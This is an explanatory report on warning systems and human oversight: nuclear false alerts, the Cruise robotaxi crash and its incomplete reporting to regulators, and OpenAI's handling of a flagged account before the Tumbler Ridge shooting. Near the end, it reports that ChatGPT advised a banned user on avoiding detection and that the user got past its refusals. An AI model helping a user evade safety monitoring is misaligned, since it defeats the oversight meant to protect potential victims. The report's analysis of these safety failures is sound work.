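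The next false alerts began on 28 May 1980 with a six-second flash of false numbers. A longer alert followed on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the times. SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

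The officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts had different numbers. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

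The fault was in the reporting equipment. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their information by another route, so its officers could not see the false report their equipment was sending.

The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, despite a software change meant to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

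NORAD changed the test message, added checks and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the crews at any indication of attack, but now normally had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages. So a person now had to approve reports that NORAD had previously sent automatically, although it had only minutes to spare.

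Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' error and prevented any irrevocable step. But GAO testified four years after its inquiry that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were assessing how close the country had come to a nuclear launch, which was many steps away, whereas GAO's phrase also covers forces that had started to move.

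According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same error could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Officers might then have launched the bombers. The good outcomes of 1979 and 1980 are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform under greater strain.

A false report may have almost reached the president outside the formal conferences. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that a call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The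 June alert began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits Kimball's date. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are uncertain.

Starting the bombers' engines was a protective response. It made sense to do this on weak evidence because it used few resources, the crews could undo it, and the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. But a protective response also sends a message to any adversary who can see it. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, which could start a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

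### Stanislav Petrov's decision

The Soviet Union also had a false alert, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and new satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that checked the satellites' warnings. The system reported one American launch, and the count then rose to five, but Petrov judged the alarm false.

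Besides Petrov's own account, a semi-official Russian history mentions the false alarm itself, though it gives a date in July. The usual explanation, sunlight reflecting off high clouds, is an inference. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the time. They also note that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year, which fits their explanation.

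Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists three: a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. Petrov also told *The Washington Post* of "a funny feeling in my gut", according to a press account in the National Security Archive.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In some he did not report an attack, and in others he telephoned his superiors to say that the alarm was false. The difference matters because, according to Forden and colleagues, the computers may already have sent the warning up the chain of command automatically. If so, Petrov could not have withheld the report, only added a human judgement to it.

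The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Petrov had mistakenly confirmed the attack, his report would more probably have led to a preliminary order that made the missiles ready to retaliate. That would still have been dangerous, and Petrov did not know how his superiors would react.

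### How much one alarm proves

Attacks are so rare that even a good sensor's alarms will nearly all be false. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a million, a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence,

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

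When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is only about 0.1%. Over a million days, the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one.

Now add a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first. Both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and both detect an attack 98% of the time. If both sound the alarm, then

P(attack | two alarms) = (0.000001 × 0.99²) / (0.000001 × 0.99² + 0.999999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.5.

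A 50% probability that an attack is real is ample reason to start aircraft engines but a terrible basis for a nuclear launch, since half of such launches would start a war by mistake.

The result also depends on how likely officers thought an attack was before the alarm. If officers in a crisis put the chance at one in a thousand per day, one alarm raises it to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99.9%. The sensors are no better in a crisis, and nobody can measure the starting probability. A crisis therefore makes officers more likely to believe a false alarm, which is the danger Sagan described.

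Petrov's first reason fits the same calculation. An attack with only five missiles was very unlikely, so the number counted against the alarm. The size of the attack would not have exposed the November 1979 alert as false, because the test scenario simulated a mass attack. The officers needed sensor data to rule that attack out.

### Why confirmation needs a different kind of sensor

The 50% figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, the probability of an attack when both sensors raise an alarm is only about 1%. If every false alarm is shared, the second sensor adds no information and the probability falls back to about 0.1%.

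The American system therefore combined infrared satellites with radar, an approach Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology". Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile's heat to a satellite, and a second satellite with the same design and viewing angle could produce the same false alarm, but radar would find no missile there. Satellites can also provide a check on radar. In October 1979 a radar wrongly identified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a threat assessment conference, but a falling rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

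Using different sensors does not protect against errors that enter after their data are combined. The false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 both began in NORAD's computers and communications equipment, not in the sensors. Officers could reject them quickly because some sensor data reached them by a separate route. If SAC had received only NORAD's processed messages, its officers would have had to rely on odd-looking numbers and a telephone call.

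### If waiting loses the chance to respond

The northern radars could not confirm a satellite's warning until about half of the 30 minutes had passed. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts even sooner, so commanders had to make full use of the short period before impact. A leader who waits for confirmation might lose both the land-based missiles and the means of giving orders. In the example above, requiring two alarms also raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to 2%.

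False alarms can cause a missed attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers busy tracing the bad data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

Some strategists also see value in making retaliation less dependent on human choice. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, for example by convincing an enemy that a surprise attack on the leadership would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, had a similar purpose. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles.

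Launching on a warning does not protect anyone from the missiles already in flight. A car that brakes late hits the vehicle ahead, but a country with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after an attack. If the attack is real, waiting means losing some weapons, while launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. When the warning is as likely to be false as true, waiting is clearly better. This argument is weaker for a country with a small arsenal that one strike could destroy, or with a command system that would not survive.

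Perimeter waited for actual explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a satellite's warning, and it could give leaders less reason to launch in a hurry. But it also left the final step to very few people. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about so much automation. He also criticized the American option to launch under attack, which he thought weakened the safeguard of confirming that an attack was really happening.

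### Commitments on human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. The statement is a political commitment, and its one sentence on nuclear weapons does not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

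The following month the U.S. Congress put a related policy into law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. Under this policy, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The section is a statement of policy, without penalties or technical requirements. It also encourages the considered use of AI to strengthen early warning networks.

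Later measures mostly concern military AI in general. The defence act for 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on advanced AI and required a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Congress's drafts of the 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has been looking for ways to use AI in missile attack warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes plans announced in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. Agahi also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, and suggests that AI could spot faulty sensors. These uses could reduce false alarms, but Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether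 a launch is a real threat.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, because AI was entering nuclear systems before adequate safeguards existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

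The 2024 commitments cover the decision to launch and its execution, but the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 arose in the information that such a decision would depend on. A president with a few minutes to decide could keep full formal control and still act on a false report. Software that merges satellite and radar data would add to this risk if officers saw only its combined assessment, because one error could then look like confirmation from two sensors. A useful safeguard would be to give officers a separate route to each sensor's data, as those at SAC had in 1980, and to require a person to compare the data before the warning goes to the president.

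## Robotaxis: stopping safely and telling the regulator

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. In a crash, its software has a fraction of a second to respond, while the company that runs it has days to file a report. Nearly all the time pressure is therefore on the protective response, whereas the officers who watched for missiles had only minutes to report. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while trying to reach a safer place to stop. Cruise then failed to tell its regulators plainly about the dragging.

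### Who supervises a driverless car

A robotaxi reacts to danger without human approval, as automatic emergency braking does, but it also does the rest of the driving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how Cruise supervised its cars. Contractors in a remote assistance centre in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, oversaw the fleet but did not watch each car continuously. They could see and hear through a car's cameras and microphones. Other contractors in San Francisco recovered disabled cars, and Cruise's own employees handled serious incidents.

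Remote staff generally respond to a car's queries or give it guidance, while the car still does the driving. They can't easily brake or steer in time in an emergency, because they must first connect and then interpret a slightly delayed picture.

Cruise answered to three main regulators. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can investigate defects and oversee recalls. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to drive without a person on board, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to charge for rides.

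### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot safely continue, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop. California's rules define this as a low-risk condition that the car enters automatically if its driving system fails, or if a human driver does not take over when asked. The car may stop where it is or pull over first.

Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest possible risk. The engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Pulling over avoids this, but the car has to move, which is safe only if nobody is in front of it or underneath it.

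### Nine seconds in San Francisco

In a filing to the CPUC, Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the crash. Koopman combined their timelines.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking first |
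| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds cause the software to order another stop |
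| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The two analyses differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, using a figure from later in Exponent's report, writes that braking as soon as she landed in the lane would have avoided contact. A rough calculation suggests the margin was small. Hard braking from 18.4 mph takes about 14 feet, so the brakes would have had to take hold within about a quarter of a second.

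The car also had earlier chances to slow down. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on the point of impact. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop.

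The software wrongly identified this frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software calculated the point of impact from its latest tracking data, which placed her beside the car.

That mistake would have mattered less if the car's digital map had not mislabelled the edge of its lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule for side collisions required it to stop. Because of the map error, the software made it pull over when it could have stayed where it was.

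The car stopped dragging the pedestrian early because of a safeguard meant for a different problem. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, one wheel's rotation stopped matching the others, and the software treated this as a loss of control over movement. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, so the parts worked as intended but their design was inadequate for the situation.

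The car had to brake urgently, but once stopped it could have waited for more information before pulling over. Suppose dragging a trapped person does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for half a minute. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. Software cannot justify an estimate that low when the car has just hit an unidentified object, and Cruise's software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chose a response. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

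Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Whether or not that was Cruise's motive, a company that responds mainly to complaints may give too much weight to keeping the road clear, because stalled cars are a frequent and visible nuisance while a person under a car is rare.

### What remote staff could see and do

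Fortune (2024) described Cruise's remote assistance centre as a room of cubicles with three screens each, where hourly workers monitored the fleet around the clock. By the time they received a three-second video of the collision, the car had already begun to pull over.

According to a Cruise employee's notes from the following week, one remote worker saw the pedestrian land on the car's hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers only after Cruise had made large job cuts. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

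The car did not wait for human judgement, and remote staff who connected five seconds after the impact had less than four seconds to understand the scene and stop the car. A person could probably have recognized the danger, since the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible on a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he writes that either waiting for remote confirmation or carrying a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Remote confirmation costs less than a safety driver, but it works only if the car recognizes that it has hit something, the connection holds and someone is free to look. A safety driver might also have slowed the car before the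 first impact.

Remote staff could also have called the emergency services, which needed no control over the car. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did so. A bystander's call alerted dispatchers about two minutes after the crash. When responders arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep the car still. A call to an ambulance service is a report, but it also helps protect an injured person, so it cannot wait as long as a report to a regulator.

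### Who at Cruise knew, and when

Contractors were the first to learn of the dragging. Some were remote staff, and another, at the scene, saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. Cruise still classified the crash as minor at first, and raised it to the most serious category about two hours later.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director who had examined data from the remote assistance centre wrote to the 77 employees then in Cruise's online "war room" that the car had moved after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath it. A 45-second video showing the movement had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until all the other data from the car had uploaded, at 6:28 a.m.

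By the time Cruise met its regulators later that morning, more than 100 employees had been told that the car had moved again after the impact. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered this movement the "biggest issue candidly". But senior managers were focused on early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the impact. Into the afternoon, it kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately afterwards, although senior communications staff knew by then that it had moved again.

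### What Cruise told each regulator

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at each meeting and answer any questions. Staff described this as letting the video speak for itself. The internet connection was poor on most of the calls.

| Agency | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video stalled, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon | The first two written reports omitted the dragging. The third, in early November, said the car had pulled the pedestrian forward |
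| California DMV | Most Cruise staff present say they played the full video. The DMV says it ended at the first stop. Nobody mentioned the dragging | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | An employee phoned and did not mention the dragging. He says he offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst says he did not | On 19 October Cruise sent the video and a written account that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |
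| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The video played clearly up to six times. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | |

The meeting with the city agencies shows that the video could convey what happened when it played properly and people watched closely. But it was a poor substitute for a statement, because viewers had to notice a slow movement after a shocking collision, and some DMV officials may have looked away.

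NHTSA's rules also required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave the task to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. A deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve the first report. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates before filing the second, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and wrote that there was nothing new. No lawyer appears to have checked it. General Motors then pressed for a fuller account, and Cruise's chief legal officer had the third report changed.

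Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send the full video to NHTSA and discuss it with the city on the same day. But some employees recalled colleagues expressing relief that the DMV had not noticed, and the investigators did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the law firm's clients included GM and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions.

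In November 2024, federal prosecutors announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

### Penalties for two different failures

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and gave two reasons. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had also not disclosed the pullover, which made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe.

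Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere within days and recalled 950 vehicles. It developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations.

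Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case over its disclosures. The fine could have reached $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). The CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500. NHTSA separately obtained $1.5 million from Cruise for the incomplete crash reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Koopman argues that Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced operations to shut down. This is uncertain because the DMV's first reason concerned only the car's behaviour and might have justified a suspension even if Cruise had been candid.

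The two failures had different causes and needed different remedies. New software could keep a car from moving after a collision, but it could not ensure that a lawyer checked a report. Better reporting would not have protected this pedestrian, because the dragging was over within nine seconds.

A clear report could have protected other people, however. On 3 October Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars went on driving in California with the same flaw for another three weeks, so although the report could have waited an hour without increasing the danger, it could not safely wait that long. A clear report would have let the DMV make its own decision sooner, though the DMV might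 not have acted at once. NHTSA had the full video on the first day and took 13 days to open its investigation.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal deadlines for reporting crashes. It took effect on 16 June 2025, and a 2026 Department of Transportation filing treats it as the current version. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver stays fully engaged. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

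| Report | Crashes covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag deploys. For automated driving systems, also any crash after which a vehicle is towed | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Monthly | Automated driving systems only: other crashes with probable property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object | The 15th of the month after the company has notice |
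| Update | Crashes already in a five-day report, if important details change | The 15th of the month after the company learns of the change |

A company has notice as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including the news media, even if the allegation is unverified. It must report what it knows by the deadline and add the rest later. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The duty lasts three years from April 2025, when the order was issued.

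NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version in force at the time, required Cruise to report within 24 hours and again after ten days. A five-day deadline gives a company more time to establish the facts, but the regulator is warned later. The extra time might not have helped Cruise, because its engineers understood the dragging about six hours after the crash, yet the person writing the reports still did not know about it a week later. A deadline cannot correct that unless the company also makes someone responsible for checking what its engineers and contractors have found.

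The order also covers only crashes, including those a car contributes to without touching anything. A car that drives into a closed lane does not trigger a report if no crash results, although the same mistake could kill a road worker next time.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after Waymo cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

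The restriction applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, although California's order applied only in that state. Waymo had offered these rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such halt of the year.

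Waymo says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, the federal order did not require the company to report them. Regulators have had to learn of problems from the public before. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in October 2023, two of the four incidents it cited had become known only through social media.

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Its published analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did these analyses itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the roads its cars use. Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet has to drive very far before a difference becomes clear.

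An average can also hide a particular weakness. A car can be far safer than a human driver on most trips and still be dangerous in construction zones, which make up a tiny share of its mileage. Cruise's executives used their cars' overall record as a reason to keep the whole fleet running. The DMV's restriction on Waymo avoids that mistake while preserving the benefits of letting the cars carry passengers on city streets.

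The freeway incidents also involved a different kind of supervisor, the police officer. Officers who hold back traffic override every driver behind them, and a driverless car has to recognize that override even though the officers have no connection to its software or remote staff.

Stopping to wait for remote staff is also more dangerous on a freeway. In San Francisco, a few more seconds in a city lane would have had little effect on other drivers. On a freeway, a vehicle approaching at 65 mph travels nearly 500 feet in the five seconds that Cruise's staff needed to connect. A robotaxi in a closed or blocked lane may therefore have to move before anyone can advise it, even though moving could endanger a road worker it has not detected.

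## Chatbots and threats of violence: closing an account or calling the police

Unlike Cruise, which had to report a crash that had already happened, a chatbot company that finds a threat of violence in a conversation has to decide whether to report an attack that may never happen. It can take steps that involve only the user, such as refusing a request or closing the account, or it can tell someone else, such as a parent or the police. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account over signs of possible violence but did not call the police. The following February the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

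### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems search messages and account activity for signs of violence and other breaches of the rules. Trained staff review anything flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which the risk is rated against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

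The flag is an input, because a reviewer can discard it before it affects anyone. The chatbot replies without human review, so it can refuse a request or give a crisis line's number within seconds.

| Response | When it happens | Who receives it | Can OpenAI undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or crisis message | During the conversation, without review | The user | Yes, in the next reply |
| Closed account | As soon as OpenAI finds a serious enough violation | The user | Yes, on appeal |
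| Notice to a parent | After automated detection and human review | A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager | No, it can only send a correction |
| Police referral | After the deeper investigation | The police, sometimes through another agency | No, and the police may already have acted |

The faster responses are easier to reverse and involve only OpenAI and the user. But they protect other people only by stopping the chatbot from contributing to an attack. Closing an account removes a source of advice but doesn't take away a gun the user already owns. The user also learns that someone noticed, and OpenAI can no longer see the user's plans unless it recognizes the same person under a new account.

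Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations. They receive a notice only in rare cases of possible acute distress, with the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to add alerts about eating disorders (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). Two months later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the distress notices had not worked. If parents have come to assume that their teenager is safe when they receive no notice, a missed notice can be worse than having no notices at all.

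OpenAI also announced in April 2026 that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user might need support. Users would consent to these messages in advance, which removes much of the privacy problem. The feature suits people who fear for themselves, but someone planning to attack others has little reason to sign up.

### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

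Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, describing how the company had handled the case (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and reviewers considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

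*The Wall Street Journal* first reported that the decision had divided OpenAI's staff. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some wanted to alert the police. The company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that represents families suing OpenAI. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement.

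On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed two family members at home, then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before dying by suicide. Canada's national police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account and gave that to the police too. OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return had missed the shooter.

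Much less is certain about the second account. In September 2026, Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* magazine published the first public description of both accounts. Follman reported that the user told ChatGPT about the ban and received advice on how to avoid being flagged again, and that ChatGPT sometimes refused violent requests but the user got past the refusals. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that Follman later told CTV News about reviewing "significant portions" of the chat history.

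OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did not flag it, the detector failed and needs to respond to weaker signs. If they did, reviewers saw a banned user return with the same interests and still did not call the police, so a better detector would not have helped.

### What "imminent" rules out

OpenAI has worded its threshold for calling the police in different ways. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, and 1News (2026) give it as an "imminent and credible" risk, and O'Leary's letter also uses "and". The Standard, however, quotes OpenAI as looking for a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan for next year would meet only the "or" wording.

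The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. Police have hardly any time to respond to an attack planned for the same evening, but if it is months away they can talk to the family, check for firearms and involve a doctor. Requiring imminence therefore excludes many of the cases where a report would be most useful. The test exists because people voice violent thoughts far more often than they act on them, and with months to go they may well drop the idea.

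OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago", and that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

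But the new criteria did not help in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had closed the account under the old ones. The letter does not mention any plan to re-examine accounts that reviewers had closed without a referral. Such a review would take little work, since the company has already identified the accounts, and it could have sent this case to the police before February. It is less certain that it would have, because the people who now say they would refer the account know what its owner went on to do. A fairer test would mix the old conversations with others and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes.

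No one can know whether a police report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Officers would have had seven months to act on it, but they might have found no grounds for an arrest.

After the shooting, O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flags are. In October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits on the information ChatGPT gives users about past mass attacks and gives teenagers about weapons. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

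### How many people a lower threshold would reach

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. If the share has not changed since then, that would be about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in September 2026.

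A company could have people read all of these conversations. Reading 1.8 million a week at five minutes each would take 150,000 hours, or about 3,750 full-time reviewers. The company could not as readily send them all to the police. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. In August 2025 it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents the company could not reach.

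The 0.15% figure covers people who may harm themselves, so this example uses an invented share for threats to others. Suppose one weekly user in 100,000, or 12,000 people a week, writes something alarming about hurting another person, and one in 1,000 of those people would go on to attack someone. Referring them all to the police would identify 12 future attackers and 11,988 people who would not attack anyone, for the same reason that nearly all missile alarms are false. At four hours of police work per case, the referrals would occupy 1,200 officers full time. Police forces around the world could handle that work between them, so the more serious problem may be the effect on the 11,988 people who would not attack anyone.

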